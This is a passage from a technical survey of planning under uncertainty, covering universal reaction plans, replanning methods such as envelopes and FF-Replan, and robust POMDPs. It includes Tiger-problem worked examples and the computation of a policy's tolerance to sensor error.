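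*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes a universal plan as a cache, a store of ready answers that uses memory to save time. Each answer covers a whole class of situations. Schoppers objected to the choice between storing everything and computing everything because he considered both extremes undesirable, but he defended using more memory than Ginsberg would.

Schoppers (1994) later disputed the count itself in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, because it assumed that the sensors are independent. Many combinations of readings cannot occur. For example, a block cannot have a clear top while another block is resting on it. Even if only the possible states are counted, the average plan is still large, with a size almost proportional to the number of those states. But his universal plans for N blocks grew only as N³, although there are about Nᴺ states. For nine blocks,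 N³ is 729 and Nᴺ is about 387 million. He attributed the difference to variables, which let one rule such as "if x is on the block you need, move x to the table" apply to every block.

*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) opens with a distinction on which Ginsberg thought all three agreed. Some reactive plans specify an action for every situation, while others are caches that cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg had already accepted such caches in his first article, where he also said he would not argue against planning for all "reasonably likely contingencies", or even for the vaguely likely ones. If anything else happened, the agent would have to plan again or remain limited by its designer's decisions.

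### A limit on small, fast plans

Structure helps with only some tasks. Jonsson and Bäckström proved in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that some families of problems have no universal plan that is small, fast, and certain to reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Most complexity theorists consider that collapse very unlikely. Small and fast here mean that the plan's size and the time to pick an action grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

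For each n, Jonsson and Bäckström's proof constructs one set of actions and one goal for all logical formulas with n true-or-false variables. Only the starting state depends on the formula. The goal is reachable exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true, and reaching it takes at most 8n³ + 2n steps. Someone with a small, fast universal plan could therefore test any formula with n variables by following the plan from the matching starting state and seeing whether it reached the goal. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had shown in 1982 that the hierarchy would collapse if such a method existed.

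The replies to Ginsberg do not affect this result, because it does not depend on independent sensors or on a typical table. Jonsson and Bäckström note that Schoppers's use of variables cannot overcome it either. It holds even for a severely restricted class of problems, in which no action makes a true condition false and each action depends on at most two conditions. But some problems do have a small, fast universal plan, including any whose shortest solutions a planner can find quickly.

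It does not favour Ginsberg's alternative either. Jonsson and Bäckström show that a complete plan is easy to construct if it may be either large or slow. It can be a large table of every state, or a short program that searches for the shortest route to the goal at every step and outputs the first action. The program plans during the task, as Ginsberg recommended, and on some problems it can take far too long.

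The search has to find a shortest route because a robot that replans after every action may otherwise never reach its goal. Suppose a robot has to ring a bell, and the lamp beside it doesn't matter. If the lamp is on, the planner returns "switch the lamp off, then ring the bell", and if it is off, "switch the lamp on, then ring the bell". Both plans work if carried out in full, but if the robot replans after flipping the switch, it gets the other plan and flips the switch again, so it never rings the bell. Jonsson and Bäckström give an equivalent example.

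### Envelopes

The alternative to a universal plan is to prepare for likely situations and plan again if another one occurs. This works if most situations never arise, the agent notices when it faces one it didn't plan for, and a good response is still available once it has finished planning.

Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues, in *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains* (1995), developed a method of this kind for agents that can see the true state. The planner selects a set of states, called the envelope, and treats everything else as a single state called OUT. If E is the envelope, the probability of leaving it from state s under action a is

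Pr(s, a, OUT) = 1 − Σ Pr(s, a, s′), summed over all s′ in E.

The planner starts with a small envelope, such as the states along one path to the goal, and computes the best policy for it. Then it adds states to make the agent less likely to leave the envelope, recomputes the policy, and repeats until time runs out. Outside the envelope, the agent follows simple reflexes. In one version, the planner keeps working while the agent acts and sends it improved policies.

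The policy depends on the value the designer assigns to OUT. If the agent can plan again, Dean and colleagues suggest estimating the value of the state it would end up in and subtracting a penalty for the planning time. But one number has to represent every state outside the envelope. Suppose the hospital robot might end up in the basement and lose 8 points getting to the ward, or fall down a stairwell and break, losing 1,000. A shortcut past the stairwell saves 1 point per trip but has a 1% chance of a fall. If the designer sets OUT to −8, the expected loss from falling appears to be 0.08 points and the robot takes the shortcut, although the true expected loss is 10. With OUT at −1,000, the robot avoids the stairwell but may also give up many points to avoid the basement.

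Dean and colleagues report that planning time grew slowly with problem size in their robot navigation experiments. They don't guarantee that a larger envelope gives a better policy unless it includes every state. They expect larger envelopes to improve the policy on average when solutions are easy to find and each action leads to only a few states, but they don't extend this expectation to mazes. In *Envelope-based Planning in Relational MDPs*, Gardiol and Kaelbling (2003) extended the approach to problems in which a complete policy would take "hopelessly long" to find.

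### FF-Replan

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes an even simpler planner, which won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004. It removes all the probabilities from the problem and gives the result to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. The agent follows FF's sequence of actions until it reaches a state that FF did not predict, and FF then plans again from there.

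There are two ways to remove the probabilities. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so the planner can choose which outcome occurs. If driving along the corridor can lead to the ward or to the basement, FF may then plan with an action that always leads to the ward.

The 2006 competition had nine types of problem with 15 problems each, and planners had 30 attempts at each problem. FF-Replan was not an official entry, but Yoon and colleagues ran the later version on the same problems. It had the highest success rate on five of the nine types and the second highest on the other four, and it beat the official winner on every type except one.

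These results support replanning only for problems like those in the competition. On many of them, a failed action did little harm and the agent could try again. FF-Replan does badly when an action can lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. Suppose a robot can take a dry route of three steps that always works, or cross a wet floor in one step with a 30% chance of permanently breaking a wheel, after which no plan can reach the goal. Both versions of FF-Replan will cross the wet floor if FF picks the shortest plan. The version that keeps only the most likely outcome leaves out the broken wheel, and the other version chooses the outcome in which the wheel doesn't break.

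Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, analysed which problems replanning can and cannot solve optimally. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if it has features that make planning with the probabilities worthwhile, mainly dead ends that a careful agent could avoid. A win for FF-Replan may therefore reflect the choice of test problems more than the merits of the method. However, even for some problems with such features, such as the triangle tireworld, where a car has to choose a route with spare tyres, planning with a well-chosen version of the problem that leaves out chance can still lead to an optimal plan.

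The competition results fit this criticism. In 2004, both versions of FF-Replan failed most attempts at three problems with dead ends. One of these involved blocks that can explode, and only the later version ever solved it, so planners that used the probabilities did no better. FF-Replan did much better on exploding blocks in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues found that the new problems gave the agent much less reason to guard against explosions. It also succeeded in more than 80% of attempts at a driving task with flat tyres, but many of those problems needed no careful choice of route, and it seems to have been lucky on others that did.

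### Bounding the probability of having to replan

FF-Replan does not estimate how often an unexpected outcome will occur. The winner of the 2008 competition simulated its partial policy many times to estimate the probability of reaching a state without a specified action, and used the result to decide whether to extend the policy.

Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Online Partial Conditional Plan Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, compute such a probability exactly for agents with noisy sensors. Their agent has to reach a goal with high probability while the probability of being in an unsafe state stays below a limit. A partial conditional plan specifies an action for the current belief and a further plan for each observation in a chosen subset. If any other observation occurs, the agent has to plan again. The probability of this is

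P(replan) = Σ Pr(o | b, a) × P(replan after o) + Σ Pr(o | b, a),

where the first sum covers the observations in the plan and the second covers the rest. For example, if the plan covers 95% of the probability at the first step and 98% after each of those observations, the total is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069.

Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki prove that the probability of failure is at most P(replan). An agent that receives only observations in the plan reaches its goal, so it can fail only after an observation outside the plan. The bound is cautious because it counts every attempt at replanning as a failure. If nine out of ten attempts succeeded, the probability of failure in the example would be about 0.007.

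Accepting a small chance of having to replan can save a lot of planning work. Suppose each step has ten possible observations, and three of them account for 99% of the probability. A complete plan for six steps has a million branches, while one that covers only the three common observations has 729. The probability of having to replan is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. It rises to 18% over 20 steps, so longer tasks need better coverage at each step.

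The planner first searches for a single sequence of actions and observations that reaches the goal safely. It then adds other observations, drawn in proportion to their probability, until P(replan) falls below a limit the user sets. Finally, it computes the belief after every observation it left out and rejects the plan if any of these beliefs is unsafe, so the agent still meets the safety limit if replanning fails. In tests on a simulated kitchen task and a chasing task, Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki found that this method scaled better than their earlier one, which computes a complete plan, and solved problems that the earlier one could not within the time limit. They also ran it on a real robot that had to pick up a can while avoiding obstacles.

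### Where replanning fails

*Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux on planning for planetary rovers and similar machines, lists four drawbacks of replanning: processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends. It also describes an alternative, plans with a branch for each contingency, as "very difficult".

Replanning can take too long even when recovery is possible. Dean and colleagues remark that it is often too slow in time-critical settings. If a robot moves at one metre per second and a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead, a plan that takes two seconds to compute comes too late. In the 2004 competition, planners had 15 minutes for 30 attempts, or 30 seconds each. The winning version of FF-Replan failed some of the larger block problems because FF took too long. Schoppers's case for stored reactions is strongest when time is short, because looking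 up a reaction is fast.

If an action can do permanent damage, the planner has to account for this before the agent acts. The final check by Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki does this by examining the beliefs that follow from omitted observations before accepting a plan. FF-Replan does not account for the risk in advance. Its later version stops choosing actions once it reaches a dead end, but by then the task has failed.

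Replanning also depends on noticing a surprise. FF-Replan's agents see the true state after every action, so they always notice when something unexpected happens. The Tiger agent with the worn microphone hears only growls that its plan covers, so nothing prompts it to plan again, even though it now loses 4.2 points a round on average.

The bound on P(replan) has a related weakness because it uses the nominal probabilities. A plan that leaves out glare, which has a nominal probability of 0.0001, can easily satisfy a limit of 1%. If glare actually occurs on 5% of trips, the robot has to replan 500 times as often as computed and exceeds the limit.

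An observation that the model rules out adds nothing to P(replan). In the Tiger problem, a plan that covers both growls has a P(replan) of zero, so Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki would call it a full plan, even though it has no branch for silence. Their safety check cannot cover silence either, because it uses Bayes' rule to compute the belief after each omitted observation, which for silence would require dividing by zero.

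The agent also cannot plan again after it hears nothing, because a POMDP planner needs a belief to start from and the agent no longer has one. Even if a programmer wrote a fixed rule to supply a belief, the new plan would come from the same model, so it would have no branch for silence either. If the cable stayed loose, the agent would listen, hear nothing, and have to plan again after every step.

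A universal plan could at least contain an entry for silence. If one yes-or-no sensor detects growls from the left and another detects growls from the right, there are four combinations of readings, and silence is the one where both read "no". Ginsberg assumes that every combination can occur, which is why the table is so large and also why it includes silence. But someone still has to choose an action for that entry, and the nominal model gives no reason to prefer one over another. The entry would be useful only if the designer had some other idea of what silence means, such as a second model in which microphones can fail.

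## Planning for a set of models

A designer who suspects the microphone might fail can give the planner more than one model. Robust planning replaces the nominal model with an uncertainty set, a set of models any of which might be the true one. The planner then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across these models.

### The worst-case objective

If U is the uncertainty set and V(π, M) is the expected value of policy π in model M, the planner solves

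max over π of [ min over M in U of V(π, M) ].

Researchers treat this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the model. If the true model is in U, the agent earns at least the max-min value on average. A POMDP with an uncertainty set is called a robust POMDP. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, argue for such sets because it is unrealistic to expect exact probabilities from past data, imprecise sensors or unsure experts.

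Suppose the designer of the Tiger agent knows only that the microphone's accuracy p is between 0.80 and 0.90. To find the worst case for the five-node controller, a program keeps an estimate V for each combination of tiger position and memory node. At a listening node, it repeatedly applies the robust update

V ← −1 + min over p of [ p × V(after a correct growl) + (1 − p) × V(after a wrong growl) ].

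Put the tiger on the left, count one round only, and start with estimates of zero at the three listening nodes. The first updates are as follows:

1. At "Left leads by 1", a correct growl leads to the safe door and 10 points, and a wrong one leads back to Start. The result is −1 + 0.80 × 10 = 7 for p = 0.80 and 8 for p = 0.90, so the program keeps 7.
2. At "Right leads by 1", a wrong growl leads to the tiger. The result is −1 − 0.20 × 100 = −21 for p = 0.80 and −11 for p = 0.90, so it keeps −21.
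3. At Start, the result is −1 + 0.80 × 7 − 0.20 × 21 = 0.4 for p = 0.80 and 3.2 for p = 0.90, so it keeps 0.4.

Further updates raise the value at Start to about 0.6 points a round. The controller's guaranteed gain is therefore much smaller than the 4.0 points computed for an accuracy of 0.85.

The planner also has to compare this controller with others, such as those that wait for a larger lead before opening a door. Longer waits leave time for fewer rounds, so the table gives the average reward per step in the endless game, ignoring the discount:

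| Lead required | Accuracy 0.75 | Accuracy 0.80 | Accuracy 0.85 | Accuracy 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 growls | −1.00 | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.81 |
| 3 growls | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.29 |
| 4 growls | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

For accuracies from 0.80 to 0.90, the robust choice is to wait for a lead of three, which guarantees a reward of 0.59 a step instead of 0.15. This choice gives up 0.10 a step if the accuracy is 0.85, and 0.52 if it is 0.90. If the designer widens the set to start at 0.75, the robust choice becomes a lead of four, and the reward at 0.85 falls to 0.63. If the designer knows only that the microphone is no worse than a coin toss, the best guarantee is −1 a step, which the agent gets by listening forever.

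### Whether nature may change its mind

The formula does not specify whether nature must keep the same model throughout. Garud Iyengar's 2005 paper on robust MDPs distinguished static uncertainty, where nature picks one model and keeps it, from dynamic uncertainty, where nature may pick again each time the agent returns to a state. He proved that both give the same value if the agent sees the true state and the set of models is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for others. In that case the agent's best policy needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its first choice.

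*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this equivalence fails for POMDPs, where agents generally need memory. The paper uses the term "stickiness" for the restriction that nature must keep one model throughout, rather than changing it according to the history.

Suppose a microphone indicates the correct side 90% of the time if it is wired correctly, and 10% of the time if its left and right channels are swapped. The agent first hears a test growl from a known door. It then hears one growl from the hidden tiger and must name the tiger's side, earning 1 point if it is right.

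Against a sticky adversary, the agent should believe the second growl if the test growl was correct and reverse it otherwise. This plan names the right side when the two growls are both correct or both wrong, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 under either wiring. A non-sticky adversary can wire the microphone correctly for the test and swap the channels afterwards, in which case the same plan succeeds 18% of the time. Against a non-sticky adversary, the agent can do no better than ignore both growls and guess, which has a value of 0.5.

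The difference is smaller in the example Bovy and colleagues use for their proof. The value is 66⅔ if nature fixes the model at the start and 65½ if nature can adjust a probability based on what has happened. Their example is rectangular, so rectangularity alone does not make the two values equal in a POMDP.

The order of moves can matter more than stickiness. In another of their examples, action a gives a reward of 300 with probability p, action b gives the same reward with probability 1 − p, and p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If nature sees the action before setting p, it can always limit the agent to an average reward of 30. If nature has to set p first, the agent can choose between the actions by tossing a coin and average 150.

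Bovy and colleagues use a delivery drone to show that the right assumption depends on the source of the uncertainty. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, which calls for a sticky adversary, whereas wind changes during the flight and calls for a non-sticky one. Some cases fall in between, as a city may try out several places for its drone detectors and then settle on one.

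A designer who is unsure whether the fault is permanent can plan against the non-sticky adversary. As Suilen noted in a seminar on this work, the resulting value is a conservative lower bound, so the guarantee still holds if the fault turns out to be permanent. But the agent then cannot use what it could have learned about the fault, which lowers the value in the microphone example from 0.82 to 0.5.

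Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier solution methods. Four let nature choose the model again at every step after seeing the action, and two make it fix a model in advance. The paper behind one of the four defined its problem as a single unknown model, but its algorithm solves the more pessimistic game.

### Current methods

Pessimistic iterative planning, the method of Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, alternates between improving a controller and finding the model that is worst for it:

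1. Compute a finite-state controller for one model in the set.
2. Compute the controller's worst-case value with robust updates like those above.
3. Use a linear program to find a model in the set that is especially bad for this controller, and return to step 1 with that model.

Step 1 trains a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to imitate a quick approximate policy. The network's memory states are then grouped into a few nodes. The program keeps the best controller it has found, since a new one may be worse than the last. Step 2 lets nature pick different probabilities at different memory nodes, so the computed guarantee is conservative.

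They tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, an aircraft has to avoid another, and the planner knows only that the probabilities governing the other aircraft's behaviour lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for the best controller from an earlier robust method. No policy could get below 94.2, the lowest worst-case cost achievable by an agent that sees the true state. On a pursuit task, the advantage was small (37.6 against 38.0), and training on a model that ignored the uncertainty sometimes worked just as well. On another task, the earlier method did better when limited to three memory nodes.

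In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) consider a finite set of models, one of which is the true one throughout, and call this a hidden-model POMDP. In their introductory example, a robot crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. A policy planned for any one place hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is in some other place. The robust controller uses its memory to work out where the obstacle is, and its chance of a collision is at most about 2% in all three models.

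Their algorithm also alternates between finding the worst model for the current policy and improving that policy, but it improves the policy by gradient ascent, adjusting the action probabilities in small steps in the direction that raises the policy's value. It merges the parts that models have in common so that it can find the worst model without checking each one separately.

The table shows worst-case performance over the whole set, scaled so that the new algorithm scores 1 when trained on the whole set. The other methods could not handle the full sets, so they trained on ten sampled models. The last column shows the new algorithm's performance when it also trained on only ten sampled models.

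| Task | Models in the set | Best other method, ten models | New algorithm, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, smaller set | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, larger set | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Training on every model helped on the three largest sets. On Avoid, training on ten models gave a better policy within the one-hour limit than training on all 1,600, so a larger set can also slow the search down. Most of the advantage on DPM came from the algorithm rather than the number of models, since the algorithm scored 0.91 with only ten.

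Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) study similar finite sets in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, where the models may differ in their transitions, observation probabilities and rewards. Their motivating example is a conservation programme for endangered birds in which experts disagree about the model. They treat which model is true as part of the hidden state, so nature's choice of a model becomes a choice of starting belief.

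Their solver builds α-vectors as SARSOP does, but repeatedly uses a linear program to find the worst starting belief and searches from there. The final policy may pick a plan at random. For example, if one plan earns 10 points in the first model and none in the second, and another plan does the reverse, choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an average of 5 points in either model.

Unlike the gradient method, this solver can prove that its result is close to the best possible, but it handles only small problems. In a version of the rock-sampling task on a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock, robust planning took 2.1 times as long as solving every model separately when there were two rocks in total, 17.7 times as long with three, and 65.1 times as long with four. On a 7 × 7 grid with three rocks, which has only 99 states and three models, the solver did not reach the target accuracy within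 an hour. When the solver finished, the guaranteed reward was close to what an agent could earn if it knew the true model, and far above what it would earn in the worst case if it planned for the wrong one.

Good results on these tasks may be weak evidence of good results on harder ones. Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025) observe in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* that a planner can solve some robust problems by considering only a limited class of strategies for nature. In the Tiger problem with accuracies from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, a correct growl is always better for the agent than a wrong one, so nature's best strategy is to choose 0.80 every time. An ordinary planner that assumes 0.80 therefore finds the robust policy.

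Krale and colleagues constructed three benchmarks on which such simple assumptions fail. They also developed a way to evaluate a policy by solving an equivalent MDP, and two upper bounds that show how far a policy might be from the best. Hard test problems are difficult to produce, even by random generation. When Bovy, Probine and colleagues generated 100 small bird-conservation problems, their solver finished 65 in under 30 seconds.

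### Observations outside every model

Robust planning works well for the worn microphone if the set of models includes its true accuracy. But however wide the set is, if every model in it gives silence a probability of zero, the worst-case value doesn't depend on the response to silence, just as with a single model. The value can depend only on responses to observations that at least one model in the set gives a positive probability.

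Some methods fix the boundary between possible and impossible observations. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues assign each transition either a range of probabilities that stays above zero or a probability of exactly zero. Every model therefore rules out the same observations, however wide the ranges are. In hidden-model and multi-environment POMDPs, one model can allow an observation that another rules out. However, all the models share one list of observations, so the modeler must include silence in it.

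Once the model includes silence as an observation, giving its probability as a range can prevent the arbitrary reactions that a single small probability causes. Suppose the designer allows the probability of silence to be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.03 for each position of the tiger. Silence could then be up to 30 times as likely for either position as for the other. After a silence at a belief of 0.5, opening either door has a worst-case expected reward of about −96, so the robust agent listens again without needing the actual ratio between the two probabilities.

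Adding a single model with silence to the set may not be enough to produce a sensible response to silence. Suppose the set contains one microphone that is 80% accurate and never silent, and another that is 90% accurate and silent once in 100 listens. A controller that waits for a lead of three earns 0.59 a step with the first. With the second, it still earns about 0.89 a step even if it opens a door at random after a silence. Its worst case is 0.59 whether it responds to silence sensibly or at random, so the max-min objective does not favor the sensible response.

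The designer also has to choose the bounds. If they are too narrow, the true model may lie outside the set, in which case the guarantee no longer applies, and if they are too wide, the agent may listen forever. For finite sets, Bovy, Probine and colleagues warn that an expert who uses a larger reward scale than the others can bias the robust policy.

Advocates of robust planning can reply that data often supply reasonable bounds. The earlier test of 100 listens was too small to show that the five-node controller makes a profit. But a controller that waits for a lead of three still earns about 0.4 points a step if the accuracy is 0.78, the lower end of the range from that test. So a modest test is enough to find a policy that is profitable across the whole range. With more data, a cautious planner gives up less reward. After about 5,000 listens at the same accuracy, the lower end of the range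 reaches 0.84, where the two controllers earn about the same.

This reply is convincing for errors that occur during testing and continue at the same rate. It is weaker for drift, since a range computed from a new microphone may not include the accuracy of a worn one. It also gives no lower limit for the probability of silence if no silence occurred during the test. Kraske and colleagues note that designers cannot always estimate a model's error in advance, so they instead take a finished policy and compute the largest deviation it can tolerate.

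## Measuring how much observation error a policy tolerates

Kraske and colleagues measure a policy's tolerance using only its nominal model and an acceptable loss. They compute how far the sensor's probabilities can move from that model before the policy exceeds that loss. As far as they know, nobody had posed and solved this problem before. The policy can come from any source, including a robust planner or a person. One of their examples is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers computed the policy with an approximate observation model.

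### The set of models

Let Z₀(o | a, s′) be the nominal probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. For a given number δ, the set contains every observation model Z′ that meets these conditions for all actions and states:

- No probability differs from its nominal value by more than δ: |Z′(o | a, s′) − Z₀(o | a, s′)| ≤ δ.
- An observation with positive nominal probability keeps a probability of at least ε_p, a small floor that the user chooses.
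- An observation with zero nominal probability keeps probability zero.
- The probabilities of all observations add up to 1.

The transition probabilities and rewards do not change. If Δ is the acceptable loss, the admissible deviation is the largest δ between 0 and 1 for which

V(Z₀) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ for every Z′ in the set,

where V is the expected value of the fixed policy. In the Tiger problem, a δ of 0.05 allows any accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90, and the accuracy may differ between the two positions of the tiger. All the probabilities may move at once, which is a harsher test than changing one at a time.

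The floor ε_p prevents a sudden jump in value. Suppose a robot waits at a door until its sensor reports that the door is open. The robot eventually gets through if that report has any positive probability, but never does if the probability is zero. The floor must not exceed the smallest positive probability in the nominal model, or the set would exclude the nominal model. Kraske and colleagues used floors of 0 and 0.01.

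Because δ is an absolute change in probability, how much a given δ matters depends on the sensor. A δ of 0.01 is a small change for the microphone. But if a sensor has 100 equally likely readings and the floor is zero, the same δ allows half of the readings to drop to zero probability and the rest to double in probability.

It also lets nature make a rare observation much more common, which helps expose policies that handle rare observations badly. For example, the hospital robot's planner could return a policy that loses 100 points on a trip with glare, because glare had a nominal probability of only 0.0001. Suppose the hospital accepts an average loss of 0.2 points per trip, the robot can meet glare at most once per trip, and no other sensor error matters. The admissible deviation is then 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.002 for this policy and 0.2 for a policy that loses only 1 point on a trip with glare,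 although the nominal values of the two policies differ by less than 0.01 points.

### Bisection, with the Tiger problem as a check

Every model within a distance of 0.02 is also within 0.03, so increasing δ only adds models to the set. The worst value in the set therefore cannot rise, so a policy that fails at some δ also fails at every larger one. This allows a search by bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest δ known to pass and the smallest known to fail.

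The five-node Tiger controller is simple enough to check by hand. If the microphone has accuracy p and q = p² + (1 − p)² is the probability that two growls agree, the controller's discounted value is

V(p) = [−1 − γ + γ²(10p² − 100(1 − p)²)] ÷ [1 − γ²(1 − q) − γ³q].

The top line is the penalty for two listens plus the expected reward from opening a door after them. The bottom line accounts for what follows, which is a new round if the growls agreed and a return to Start if they did not. Kraske and colleagues do not give their discount factor for this problem. With the common choice of 0.95, the value at an accuracy of 0.85 is 19.37.

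A wrong growl is never better for this controller than a correct one, so the worst model in the set has an accuracy of 0.85 − δ for both positions of the tiger. If the acceptable loss is 85%, the value must stay above 2.906, and the search goes as follows:

1. Test δ = 1, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. They all fail. At 0.0625 the worst accuracy is 0.7875 and the value is −3.4.
2. Test 0.03125. The worst accuracy is 0.819 and the value is 8.8, so it passes.
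3. Test the midpoint of the last two, 0.046875. The value is 2.907, which passes narrowly.
4. Continue until the gap between the largest pass and the smallest failure is below a chosen tolerance. A tolerance of 10⁻⁷ takes 24 halvings of the original range.

The program returns the largest δ that passed. If δ = 1 passes at the outset, it returns 1 and stops.

The answer is 0.0469, the same as Kraske and colleagues report for a loss of 85%. For a loss of 5%, the formula and their program both give 0.0031. Discounting has little effect on the result. At an accuracy of 0.803, the controller's average reward per step falls from 1.08 to 0.21, a loss of about 80%.

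Someone calibrating the microphone would need about 220 test listens to narrow the usual 95% interval to 0.0469 on either side, and about 51,000 to narrow it to 0.0031. The worn microphone, with an accuracy of 0.75, differs from the nominal model by 0.10, more than twice the deviation at which the policy loses 85% of its value.

### The worst case when the sensor can vary with the history

Each test in the search requires computing the policy's worst value over the whole set. Most problems have no simple formula for this value like the one above, and the method depends on whether the altered sensor model must stay fixed (sticky) or may change with the history (non-sticky).

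In the non-sticky case, Kraske and colleagues prove that the same worst-case sensor probabilities can be used after all histories that lead to the same memory node. This is because the controller's future behaviour depends only on its node, and the limits on the sensor probabilities are the same after every history. An endless task has infinitely many histories, but it is enough to find one set of probabilities for each node. If the task has a time limit, one set for each node and remaining number of steps is enough.

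The program represents the policy and the world together as an interval Markov chain, a chain of random moves in which each probability may lie anywhere within a range. Combining the world's move and the sensor's reading into one step of the chain would allow the probabilities of where the robot goes to change, even though only the sensor is supposed to be uncertain. Suppose an action leads to room 1 or room 2 with probability 0.5 each, and in either room the sensor is right with probability 0.8. The four combinations of room and reading have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. With δ = 0.1, each can move by 0.05. The probabilities could then be 0.45 and 0.15 for room 1, and 0.35 and 0.05 for room 2. These still add up to 1, but the probability of reaching room 1 has risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

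Kraske and colleagues avoid this by splitting each step in two. First the state changes according to fixed probabilities, and then the sensor produces a reading with probabilities within the allowed ranges. To keep the total value unchanged, they apply the square root of the discount factor at each half-step.

The program finds the worst value by applying robust updates to this chain. At each sensor step it gives every reading its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the readings with the worst consequences, up to each reading's maximum. The problem can also be written as a linear program, so computing time grows at most polynomially with the number of states in the chain. Bisection repeats the computation only a modest number of times.

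Taken literally, the published definition lets the probability of each move to a new memory node vary by up to δ above or below the total probability of the observations that cause it. If two observations lead to the same node, both could rise by δ, so their total could rise by 2δ. The range is then too narrow, and the computed tolerance could be too large. This does not affect the Tiger result, because the microphone has only two readings. For a sensor with many readings, giving each observation its own branch would avoid the problem.

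### The worst case for one altered sensor

A sticky adversary must use the same sensor probabilities at every node. The program therefore treats each unknown probability as a parameter that appears in many places, which makes the model a parametric Markov chain. Each action-state pair with k possible observations needs k − 1 parameters, because the probabilities sum to 1.

Sharing parameters between nodes makes the calculation harder, because changing a parameter to hurt the agent at one node may help it at another. The worst-case values therefore have to be found for the whole chain at once. Kraske and colleagues show that no method can do this in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The best general bound they give on the running time is exponential in the number of parameters.

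In practice they use parameter lifting, which Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues introduced in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models: Faster Than Ever* (2016). It works as follows:

1. Give each state of the chain its own copy of the parameters, so that nature no longer has to choose the same value everywhere.
2. Solve the resulting easier problem with standard methods. Its worst value is at least as bad as the true one.
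3. If this bound is too cautious, split the ranges of the parameters into smaller ones and repeat the calculation for each part.

The copies of a parameter cannot differ by much within a small range, so the bound approaches the true answer as the parts shrink. But the number of parts can grow quickly. Halving the ranges of 10 parameters gives 1,024 parts, and halving them again gives about a million.

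A non-sticky adversary is at least as powerful as a sticky one, so the non-sticky admissible deviation is never larger than the sticky admissible deviation. A designer can therefore use the non-sticky deviation as a cautious substitute when the sticky one takes too long to calculate.

### Results and running times

Kraske and colleagues tested policies from SARSOP on three standard problems: Tiger, sampling rocks on a 5 × 5 grid, and deciding whether to feed a baby after hearing whether it cries. The table gives the non-sticky admissible deviation for several acceptable losses, as percentages of the nominal value.

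| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 45% loss | 65% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0260 | 0.0367 | 0.0469 |
| Sampling rocks | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crying baby | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.2622 | 0.3848 | 0.4980 |

The rock-sampling policy never loses more than 34.8%, even at δ = 1. This is probably because the robot also earns a fixed reward for leaving the grid, which doesn't depend on its rock sensor. The Tiger policy is far more sensitive to observation error because opening the wrong door loses ten times as much as opening the right one earns.

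As a check, they drew at least 100,000 random models for each problem from the extreme points of the set. None caused a loss beyond the computed limit. The worst sticky models drawn caused as much loss as the worst non-sticky ones, so the non-sticky answer was not overly cautious on these problems. For Tiger, the sticky program gave 0.0470 at a loss of 85%, almost the same as the non-sticky result, although it counted only 21 steps and did not discount them.

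The running times differ much more. The acceptable loss in these tests was 10%. The sticky times include only the work done by Storm, the program that performed the parameter lifting.

| Problem | States | Parameters that affect the result | Non-sticky time (seconds) | Sticky time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 3 × 3 grid | 73 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Rocks, 5 × 5 grid | 801 | 2 | 1.7 | 121 |
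| Rocks, 7 × 7 grid | 6,273 | 2 | 351 | 12,487 |
| Rocks, 8 × 8 grid | 16,385 | not reported | 1,844 | not reported |
| Tiger, 3 steps | 8 | 4 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 8 | 0.006 | 277 |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 10 | 0.013 | out of memory |
| Tiger, 7 steps | 16 | 12 | 0.015 | out of memory |

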